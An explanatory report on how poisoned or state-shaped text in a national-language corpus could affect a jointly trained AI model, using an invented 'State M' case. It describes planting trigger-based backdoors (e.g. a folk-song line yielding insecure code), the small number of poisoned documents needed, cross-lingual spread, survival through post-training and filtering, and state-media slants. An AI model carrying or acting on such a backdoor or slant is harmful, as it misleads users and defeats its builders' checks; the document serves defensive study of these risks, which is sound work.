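# Checking training data for poisoning when only the contributing state can read the language

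## The problem: a shared model and a corpus few outsiders can read

Data poisoning means putting text into an AI model's training data to make the model behave in a way its builders do not want. The usual example is an outsider who plants web pages and hopes that a developer's software will collect them. In a joint lab, where several states, some of them rivals, train one AI model together, the poisoned text could come from a member. Each member would contribute a national-language corpus, a large collection of text in its own language, and some of those languages have few fluent readers outside one country. The other members would then have to decide whether to train the shared model on millions of documents that almost none of their own people can read, supplied by a government with which they may be in dispute.

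No joint lab of rival states exists, so any claim about checking such a corpus rests on indirect evidence from poisoning experiments, audits of existing training data, studies of state media, and the experience of institutions that faced the same language problem for other reasons.

### How a language model learns from text

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the developer runs the model over an enormous corpus and scores each prediction against the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training software then adjusts the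 weights slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next batch of text. Meta pretrained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The model learns grammar, facts, style and opinion all in this way. The penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true or false, or whether it comes from a reporter's account or a ministry's press release. A claim that recurs often in the corpus becomes a more probable continuation. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Prelude 9B*, the first official model from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM, is a base model. It cannot hold a conversation or refuse a request, and the consortium warns users not to mistake its fluency for accuracy.

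Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on worked examples of good answers, then collects people's judgements of its answers and trains it to give the kind they prefer. Meta did both with Llama 3.1. A lab should not count on post-training to undo the effects of bad text in the base model's training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training texts without damaging the model. That is a good reason to check a corpus before training on it.

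### Backdoors and slants

Poisoned text can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. Suppose some documents in a corpus contain an odd line from a folk song, always followed by code with the same security hole. A model trained on enough of these documents may write sound code except when a request includes the line. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the testers would not know to include the line.

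Text can also give the model a slant, a general shift in what it says about a subject that needs no trigger. To produce one, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an openly available model with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country. Training on the same number of ordinary Chinese web documents did not change the original answer.

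These two kinds of harm present reviewers with different problems. A backdoor is hard to find because it can occupy a tiny part of the corpus, on any subject, and most readers will never come across it. Once someone finds a folk song that keeps turning into faulty code, there is little to dispute. A slant is spread over many documents and shows up as soon as a tester thinks to ask the right question, but it is hard to decide whether anyone has done anything wrong, because the articles behind it may all be a fair sample of what that country's newspapers print. The scripted articles in the Llama 2 experiment first appeared in Chinese newspapers, and Waight and colleagues describe the influence of state media on models as similar to data poisoning except that it does not require intent.

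### Why a joint lab would want the text anyway

The simplest way to avoid poison in a national-language corpus is to refuse the corpus, but the lab's model would then be worse in that language. HiTZ, a Basque language-technology centre, trained Llama 3.1 further on Basque text. The resulting model, *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2*, beat the original by a large margin on Basque tests. In a public contest it came third, behind versions of Claude and GPT-4 and ahead of every other model of its size.

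The gain looks smaller where the language already has plenty of text. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project, further trained the same Llama model on roughly 230 billion words of regional text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. According to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, the text includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. *Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026) compared the result with its base model and two newer ones on a benchmark of 104,847 questions about the region's food, geography, traditions and public figures. Latam-GPT got 39.5% right, against 31.3% and 27.1% for the newer models. Araujo attributes the gap to relevant facts missing from the newer models' training data. That can only be part of the explanation, since the unmodified Llama already scored 37.6% and both newer models are less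 than half its size. The regional text added about two points to Llama's score. However, the score on a test of general reasoning in Spanish fell from 61.5 to 45.8, because further training on a finished model tends to overwrite what it had learned. A joint lab that mixed in the national text from the start would probably avoid most of that loss.

The benefit was largest where the model had seen least of the language before, as one would expect, but this is thin evidence because it comes from only two projects, which measured different things. If the pattern holds, the corpora a joint lab has most reason to want are also the ones it is least able to check.

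A state that pays for a shared model will also want it to work in its own language, and will resent being told that its national library is a security risk. One of the main arguments for building such a model is that states that depend on foreign AI import the values of whoever trained it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the harms of dependency. Joint training gives every member a say in those values, but any member that supplies text can also use it to shift them quietly.

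### Why the usual checks fail

A lab checks English text almost without noticing. Any engineer can open a random document and see whether it makes sense. Filters for spam and abuse work best in English, and if a passage on an obscure subject looks wrong, there is usually a colleague who knows the subject.

Much less of this is available for a single-state language, which is a language most of whose speakers live in one country. Waight and colleagues, who needed such languages for a comparison of 37 countries, set the threshold at 70% of speakers, which is a reasonable working definition. Under that definition, a language with ten million speakers could have three million of them abroad. But the lab needs outside readers, people fluent in the language who do not answer to the contributing state (the member that supplied the text). Many emigrants have parents or property in the old country,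 or hold its passport, so they may still answer to it. From the rest, the lab has to find people with the education to judge legal or technical prose and the patience to read it all day.

Software helps less than in English, because translation systems and filters are also trained on text in the language and work poorly when there is little of it. Some of that text may come from the government under review. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million articles from state media, found that state media make up a substantial share of all web data in several smaller languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

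Fluency in the language is not enough to recognize a planted trigger either. Chinese internet users have long written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, to get past censors. A student with excellent Chinese and no knowledge of the crackdown would take it for a misprint, and a translation program would translate the words correctly without conveying what they refer to. Every country has its own references like this, such as a politician's nickname or the choice between two names for one town. A planted trigger and a harmless joke could both look just like one of these references.

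Low-resource languages and strategically sensitive text pose different difficulties, which call for different remedies. Low-resource languages have little digital text and few language tools. A lab will struggle to read a corpus in such a language even if it consists of recipes and parish newsletters of no interest to any government, especially since low-resource corpora tend to be full of garbled and mislabelled text that nobody planted. Strategically sensitive text, on borders, wars or leaders, is just as serious a problem in languages that outsiders read well. On the war in Ukraine, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* notes that Russian media stress who holds a territory in fact, while Ukrainian media stress whose it is under international law. A lab could hire hundreds of people who understand every word of the Russian articles, and they might still disagree about which ones belong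 in a shared model's training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that works only in Russian and English. Russian writing fills a larger share of its training data than it would in a model built for many languages, so the outlook of that writing may come through more in its answers. The study offers this as a likely explanation but did not test it separately.

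A single-state language is not always a low-resource one. The 37 countries in the comparison include Japan, whose language has abundant text and good tools, and Turkmenistan, whose language has neither. More readers and better translation would solve much of the problem of a low-resource corpus. For politically sensitive text, the members also need an agreed rule about what they will accept. The worst case for a joint lab is a corpus that is both hard to read and politically sensitive.

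### The nearest real projects

Existing multi-country projects mostly escape the problem, because their members are on good terms and can usually read one another's text. OpenEuroLLM drew on published datasets in 35 languages for Prelude, with English, mathematics and code making up 80% of the mix. Latam-GPT, which released its model in June 2026, involves about 60 institutions from 15 countries (TeleSemana, *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure*, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues go further, proposing that mid-sized powers build advanced models together and pool their national datasets. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project led by the United States and eight partners. China would be encouraged to join later, which would make the project a joint lab of rivals. Governments have so far agreed to looser forms of cooperation.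 In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

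### An invented case: State M

There is no real case to follow, so this example is invented. State M belongs to a joint lab with several other states, including at least one rival. Its language is a low-resource, single-state language. State M offers the lab 10 million documents, including newspapers, court judgments, schoolbooks and parliamentary debates. They average about 400 words each, for a total of about 4 billion. The joint corpus holds 1 billion documents, so State M's share is 1%. The other members have six outside readers between them.

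These figures are modest. At Latam-GPT's ratio of about 1.3 tokens per word (230 billion words to about 300 billion tokens), State M's text would come to a little over 5 billion tokens. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8* describes a Basque corpus of 4.3 million documents and 4.2 billion tokens. The joint corpus is also small by current standards. If its other documents are as long as State M's, it has around 520 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude. A real lab would have more text to check than this one.

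Even so, the six readers cannot get through it. At 250 words a minute, reading 4 billion words once takes about 267,000 hours. Six people reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 22 years, not counting time to look things up or discuss doubtful passages. State M may well be honest, and its text may be what it appears to be. It could supply as many fluent reviewers as the lab asked for, but they would all answer to State M.

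## How poisoned text in one language affects the whole model

State M's text makes up 1% of the joint corpus. Poisoning in that text would pose little risk to the other members if 1% were too small to matter, if any damage affected only the model's behavior in State M's language, or if post-training removed the damage. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly on models much smaller than a joint lab would build.

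### How much poisoned text it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models to find out how the amount of poison needed changes with model size. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). The team gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times to allow for chance.

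The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model would write after seeing the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty −log *p* per token. A text with a perplexity of 200 is as hard to predict as random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. The team counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the backdoor failed at every size.

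Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Although the share fell by a factor of more than 20, the outcome hardly changed. Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the text from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, on clean and poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

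In State M's contribution, 250 documents would be one in 40,000. The joint corpus, at about 520 billion tokens, is only twice the size of the largest corpus in the experiment, so it would not be surprising if a similar number planted the same behaviour there. It is much less certain that they would plant a behaviour a hostile state might want. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write faulty code or ignore its safety training than to make it write gibberish. Anthropic also says it is unclear how far the pattern holds as models grow.

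*Gaperon* (2025), a project that trained a family of English–French models, planted harmless triggers that switch the language of the output. The triggers worked about 99% of the time in a larger model, with 24 billion parameters. However, the project used 25,600 samples per trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, so this does not show that 250 samples would have been enough.

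A slant is harder to measure than gibberish. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured it using pairs of rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing a small amount of material that favoured one company in the pair. Then they gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the promoted company. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added at each share of the training tokens.

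| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |

At the highest share of poison, the shift was about 20 points whatever the size of the model. Graf and colleagues gave every model about 40 tokens per parameter, so at an equal share the larger models were also trained on more poison. The similar shifts therefore don't establish that a slant depends on the share of poison rather than the count, which decided the outcome for a backdoor.

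In two of three comparisons, however, models that read similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, even though their poisoned shares differed tenfold. The smallest model at 0.01% read about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, while the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% read about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1. At ten times those shares, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The third comparison fits less well. At between 500,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the largest by only 11.2. Because model size also varied, these results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share.

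A test on post-training data separated the effects of count and share more cleanly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a favourable attitude to Catholicism, with no trigger, and varied both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the whole set. 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so doubling the count made no difference when the share stayed the same.

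### Why count matters for some poison and share for other

A possible explanation is the penalty that training minimizes. Suppose a context is followed in the corpus *a* times by a poisoned continuation and *b* times by a clean one. If the model gives the poisoned continuation probability *p* and the clean one 1 − *p*, the total penalty is −*a* log *p* − *b* log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Training therefore pushes the model towards giving each continuation a probability equal to its share of the times the context appears.

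For a backdoor, the context includes the trigger, which clean text almost never contains, so *b* is close to zero and *p* is close to 1. Adding another billion clean documents would not weaken the association, because none of them would contain the trigger followed by something else. The attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the association, which would explain why a roughly fixed number worked at every size.

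For a slant, the context is something ordinary, such as a question about a disputed border, and clean text contains plenty of other answers. If 250 poisoned documents give one answer and 750 clean documents give the other, the best value of *p* is 25%. If the lab collects ten times as much clean text on the subject, the ratio becomes 250 to 7,500 and *p* falls to about 3%. The attacker would then need ten times as much poison to keep the slant at its original strength.

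This explanation is a simplification, since models also generalise between similar contexts and training stops well before it reaches the best value everywhere. None of the studies above tested it directly, but it fits both the gibberish experiments and the result on attitudes to Catholicism, and it is probably safe to use as a working assumption.

If it is right, the danger of a slant depends on State M's share of the text that could counteract it, rather than on its 1% of the whole corpus. That text is other writing on the same subject, probably in the same language. State M's share could be close to 100% for subjects such as its own land reform or courts, and for text in its own language, even if it had no intention of influencing anyone. The Llama 2 experiment with scripted news was similar, since the original model had seen little Chinese of any kind.

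Graf and colleagues suggest that outsiders may also find it easier to saturate the web in a lower-resource language. They estimate that text planted in public comment sections could get into about 0.13% of the documents in a large web collection and pass the usual filters. That is about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to one widely used training corpus. If State M copied its newspapers from their websites, it may have copied readers' comments with them, so finding 250 poisoned documents in its contribution would not prove that State M put them there.

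### Whether poison crosses into other languages

In several experiments, a change made in one language during post-training also appeared in others. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the instruction data (worked examples of requests and answers) for one or two languages, then translated the trigger and tested the model in languages whose data was clean. Their main tests used BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, in 12 languages.

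The backdoor spread unevenly when only one language was poisoned. Poisoning the Chinese examples made a planted hateful phrase appear in more than half of the English and Vietnamese tests, but most other languages were less affected. When both Portuguese and Vietnamese were poisoned, the phrase appeared in 71% of tests on average, and in more than 98% of tests in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. GPT-4o, a far more capable model, produced the planted behaviour in 99% of tests on average across 26 languages. The backdoor also spread more easily in larger BLOOM models than in smaller ones.

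A change without a trigger can also spread across languages. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment with Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two assistants that had learned to refuse dangerous requests. Further training on harmful examples in one language made both models answer such requests in every language tested. They could still answer ordinary questions in many languages, so a lab that tested only general ability would not have noticed the change.

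How far a backdoor spreads between languages seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models of similar size to rate how toxic a text is, and planted a trigger to make them rate neutral text as toxic. They poisoned one language at a time and tested in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya, but these averages include tests in the poisoned language. The table separates those tests from tests in the other languages and adds the results for Hindi, the only one of the six that is neither Germanic nor Romance.

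| Model | Success in the poisoned language | Success in the other five | Success in the other five when Hindi was the poisoned language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98% | 66% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 11% | 17% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 1% | 1% |

In Aya, the backdoor worked well in the poisoned language and almost nowhere else. In Gemma, it spread freely between the European languages. English poison also reached Hindi in 93% of tests, but Hindi poison stayed in Hindi. In Llama, however, Hindi poison spread more than the average and reached 36% of the German tests, so a lab can't assume that poison will stay contained when a contributor's language is unlike the others. Beniwal and colleagues left low-resource languages for later work, so their results don't cover a language like State M's.

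Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) failed to repeat the BLOOM and GPT-4o findings on smaller models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, they used three models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters and instruction data in English, Chinese and French. They poisoned either the English or the Chinese examples, using two methods of preparing the poison, and looked for a planted brand name in answers in the other two languages. The brand name appeared in 0% of tests for all 24 combinations of model, method and language pair.

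Li and colleagues suggest that small models do not connect their languages closely enough for a backdoor to pass from one to another. Among the BLOOM models, transfer increased with size, which supports this. If they are right, a joint lab should give more weight to the earlier, more worrying results, because its model would be large.

The failure may have other causes, so the 24 zeros are weaker evidence than they look. When Li and colleagues poisoned the English examples for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the brand name appeared in only about 1% of the English tests, so there was hardly any effect to carry over to other languages. They also chose one of the harder cases. Brand names had spread poorly from most single languages in tests by He and colleagues, who got strong results only after poisoning two languages at once. Li and colleagues did not try that.

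All of these experiments changed the model after pretraining. A national-language corpus goes into pretraining itself, and the best evidence on that stage concerns facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts about things that do not exist, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They added these to the pretraining text of bilingual models, with each fact appearing between zero and 1,000 times in each language. Then they fitted an equation to the results:

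accuracy in language A = *α* + *β*<sub>A</sub> × (appearances in A) + *β*<sub>B</sub> × (appearances in B)

The ratio *β*<sub>B</sub>/*β*<sub>A</sub> measures how much seeing a fact once in the other language helps the model answer, relative to seeing it once in the language of the question. In models with 360 million parameters, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. At 0.9%, a thousand appearances in Arabic would help the model answer in English about as much as nine appearances in English. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%, which is still very low.

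The main obstacle to facts carrying over between languages seems to be that the two languages use different tokens. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in using separate sets of tokens, and nothing carried over between them. When they replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary before training, the value of a fact seen in the other language rose to as much as 12.6%. A joint lab might well want to use a method like this so that the model could draw on each member's knowledge in every language, but this would also help any false claims in State M's text reach the other languages.

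Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with real facts in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence mentioning the subjects of certain facts. Most of what the model had learned about those subjects in English did not carry over into Persian. Facts about subjects that were common in the English text carried over more often than facts about rare ones. The lab has the opposite concern, that claims will spread out of the smaller language. If frequency matters in the same way there, a claim about a subject that State M's newspapers often cover would be more likely to spread than a claim about a subject mentioned in only a few obscure documents.

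Timing is one plausible reason why behaviours spread so easily between languages in some models while facts spread so little. By post-training, a large model already handles many languages with partly shared machinery, so a change to how it responds can affect all of them. A fact in the pretraining text is tied more closely to the words that state it. But the two groups of experiments also used different models and measured different things. None of the experiments planted a backdoor in one language during pretraining and then looked for it in the others, which is the test that would matter most to a joint lab.

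Until someone runs that test, a lab could reasonably expect false claims in State M's text to stay mostly in State M's language, but it should not assume the same of a backdoor. It should also be stricter with worked examples that State M supplies for post-training than with State M's newspapers, because post-training is where researchers have seen changes cross languages.

State M's corpus could do harm even if the model kept languages perfectly separate. A national corpus usually contains material in other languages, such as English abstracts and quotations, as well as computer code. In the folk-song example, the damage would be in the code, which programmers everywhere use. A slant confined to State M's language would also affect everyone who uses the shared model in that language, including emigrants and minorities in other member states.

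### Whether the effect lasts

There is some evidence that post-training can remove the effects of poisoned training data, at least for slants. Graf and colleagues measured the shift in favour of one company, then put the same models through ordinary, unpoisoned instruction tuning. At the highest share of poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%, or between one and three percentage points.

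If that trend continues, a large model would lose most of such a slant. But the result comes from one round of tuning, on English statements about companies. A lab will probably have few worked examples in State M's language, and tuning the model mostly in other languages might leave a slant in that language untouched, for the same reasons that facts fail to carry over from one language to another.

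Backdoors appear to be more durable than slants. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, but they did not test it against realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) and found that a backdoor planted only in pretraining, in 0.1% of the corpus, survived clean post-training. It survived more strongly as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore shed a slant more easily than smaller ones do, but a backdoor less easily. Such a difference would be expected from the reasoning about count and share, because clean post-training examples include ordinary questions, which can correct a slant, but do not include the backdoor's trigger.

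Training aimed at unsafe behaviour does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Li and colleagues gave each of five models a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests after a trigger, then trained each one further on refusals. In one version of Qwen, the backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6%. In the other four models, it rose by between two and eight percentage points. These rises may mean little, because with only 50 test requests, two points is one more request answered. But a lab could not have known in advance whether the training would work on its model.

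A lab could also try to clean the text before training. Some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. They planted several kinds of poison in web documents and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph. Gibberish survived in about 1% of the documents, and claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. A third kind paired a trigger with an unsafe answer. The answer survived 70% of the time, but the trigger only 7%.

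Rewriting therefore seems useful against backdoors with strange-looking triggers, since it removes the trigger even when it leaves the rest of the document intact. It would do much less about a slant, because a good paraphrase keeps the slanted meaning. It might also fail against a trigger that reads as an ordinary phrase, which a careful rewriter would have no reason to change.

Draganov and colleagues showed that some poisoning also survives filtering, even when the filter is a language model that has been told exactly what to look for. A lab that had rewritten and filtered all of State M's text would still need to test the trained model for backdoors and slants.

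## Setting a standard: national viewpoint, propaganda and poison

Before the lab filters State M's text or tests a model trained on it, the members have to agree on what they are looking for. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* quotes Russian state media as writing that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian state media as writing that Russia "annexed" it. A Russian reviewer would probably pass "rejoined" and flag "annexed", and a Ukrainian reviewer would do the reverse, though both could be doing their jobs conscientiously.

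*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, on which Western models did worse in Chinese than in English. It attributes this to "systematic contamination" of Chinese training text with content that follows the Chinese Communist Party's line. The Chinese government would call the same content a correct description of its territory. Some of the causes the study suggests involve no tampering. Mainland China has about 60 times Taiwan's population, and Taiwan's strict copyright law keeps some Taiwanese text out of training data.

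An outside rater would not settle such disputes for long, because ratings change. State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control their news outlets, moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from its independent to its controlled category in 2025. As a result, 58% of the American state-media pages in the English part of *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* now count as controlled, up from none under the previous year's ratings.

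### A standard that one developer has already used

The Latvian company Tilde set a standard for Russian text when it trained a model for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026), the company first removed websites that EU law bans, including several Russian state outlets. It then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics by which words tended to occur together, and dropped the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The team knows of no earlier model whose developers did this.

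Their main reason was that Russian law punishes one side of these arguments. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web text about the war does not show the range of what Russians think. This is a better reason than dislike of the content because it concerns the conditions people wrote under, and a joint lab could apply it to any member.

The filter was cruder than the reason for it, because dropping a whole topic also drops any dissent that got past the censors. Bergmanis and colleagues admit that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. Tilde could single out Russian text because no Russian institution had a say in the project. State M would have a say in a joint lab and would be unlikely to accept a filter that applied only to its language.

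The members should write their standard before anyone reads the corpus. If they wait, each government will find the passages it dislikes and argue for a rule that catches them. If they agree on the rule in advance and it covers every member's newspapers, each government has a reason not to ask for too strict a rule.

### Six studies of state media in language models

The best evidence on how a national viewpoint can affect a model comes from Waight and colleagues. Their Llama 2 experiment was one of six linked studies published together in *Nature* in May 2026. Five concern China, and the last compares 37 other countries.

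The first study looked for official text in CulturaX, an open training set built from web crawls that contains about 189 million Chinese documents. The team compared these documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. To compare two documents, they split each into overlapping five-word sequences. If the documents contain *m* and *n* different sequences and share *k* of them, the score is roughly *k*/√(*mn*). The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, so two 400-word articles would match if they shared a single passage of about 84 words.

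About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was similar for documents about football and the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for documents that named particular leaders or political institutions. When the team ran the same comparison with Chinese Wikipedia, only 0.13% of documents matched.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a site the team could identify as a government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's and a machine manufacturer's. Most matching documents were not full reprints, and the team thinks the most likely explanation is that standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. A lab that checked only the sources of State M's documents could therefore miss most of the text that State M's government had shaped.

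Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized official phrases. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the official articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models produced a near-copy of the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The team also found that the official phrases had more possible endings in ordinary Chinese text than the comparison phrases did, which suggests that the models did not complete them just because they were easier to guess.

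In the third study, which used Llama 2, the team asked the retrained models 144 questions about China in Chinese. The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Those articles came to at most 3.3 million tokens, since the team trained on no more than 512 tokens from each. The effect spread most strongly to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, in line with how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. Questions in English also showed some effect.

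In this study, news that the state controlled but had not scripted also made the answers more favourable, as did ordinary Chinese web pages, although both had less effect than the scripted articles. All three kinds of text had less effect when the team translated the later instruction training from English into Chinese. A lab with good post-training data in State M's language might therefore undo part of a slant.

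#### Asking the same question in two languages

The fourth study looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. A model tends to draw more on text in the language of the question, so Chinese state media should affect its answers in Chinese more than those in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 each question once in Chinese and once in English, then translated the answers into the same language so that judges could not tell which was which. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions not about China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

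The team repeated this on more models, with a language model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese question won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the higher percentage. In the fifth study, the team replaced its own questions with 952 that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern.

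These results may simply reflect that people who write in Chinese think better of China, with or without state propaganda. The sixth study helps to test this explanation. It used the same method on 37 countries with single-state languages, with about 134 questions per country. If national pride were the whole explanation, models should give more favourable answers about Denmark in Danish and about Turkmenistan in Turkmen. For the countries with the freest press, the language of the question made little difference, or answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. For countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable. The pattern generally disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages.

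#### What the studies leave open

The 37-country result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text their languages have online, and any of these differences could contribute to the result. Waight and colleagues say that each of their six findings, taken alone, could have a more innocent explanation, and they base their case on how well the six fit together. They also note that they could measure only part of the state's influence on Chinese text.

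The Llama 2 experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a given number of articles, because the model was trained on the scripted news last and models retain recent text better. If the lab mixed State M's newspapers evenly into the joint corpus, the same number of articles would probably have a weaker effect. The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 with similar results, but the articles again came last in training.

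Messing, a member of the team, has since built a website that repeats several of the original studies on newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of these models still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. Across 38 countries (the original 37 and China), the correlation between press freedom and how favourable the answers are in the national language is −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

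The newer models also completed many more of the official phrases. Some of that increase may come from a change in method, because *Memorization Evidence* explains that these models received a more explicit instruction to continue the text without comment. The website leaves out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may give a misleading picture of the model.

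DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, also shows that the two-language method can understate a slant. Its Chinese answer about China was the more favourable one only 59% of the time, but *Model Audit* points out that the gap is small because the model's English answers are strongly favourable too. *Cross-Model Audit* instead compares different models' answers in the same language, and finds DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both. A joint lab that compared only State M's language with English could likewise miss a slant that had reached both languages.

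### Harm without intent

In the Chinese case, an official wrote a script for newspaper readers, an editor printed it, a company copied a paragraph onto its website, and a web crawler collected the page. Nobody in that chain needed to be thinking about AI. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found has so far been unintentional, but they worry that states will now start to seek it. In Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), Hannah Waight argues that AI does not learn from the internet in a neutral way, because institutions and power have already shaped the text it learns from.

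The team expects an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats its key ideas in the same words, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is used mostly in one country. A ministry in State M could easily meet all these conditions through its normal work.

This kind of influence can also be useful. The team ran a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, which differ between countries, and found signs that health authorities shape models' answers in the same way. A parent in State M who asks the shared model when a baby needs its next injection would want the ministry's answer. A standard that rejected all government-influenced text would exclude the vaccination schedule as well as the editorials.

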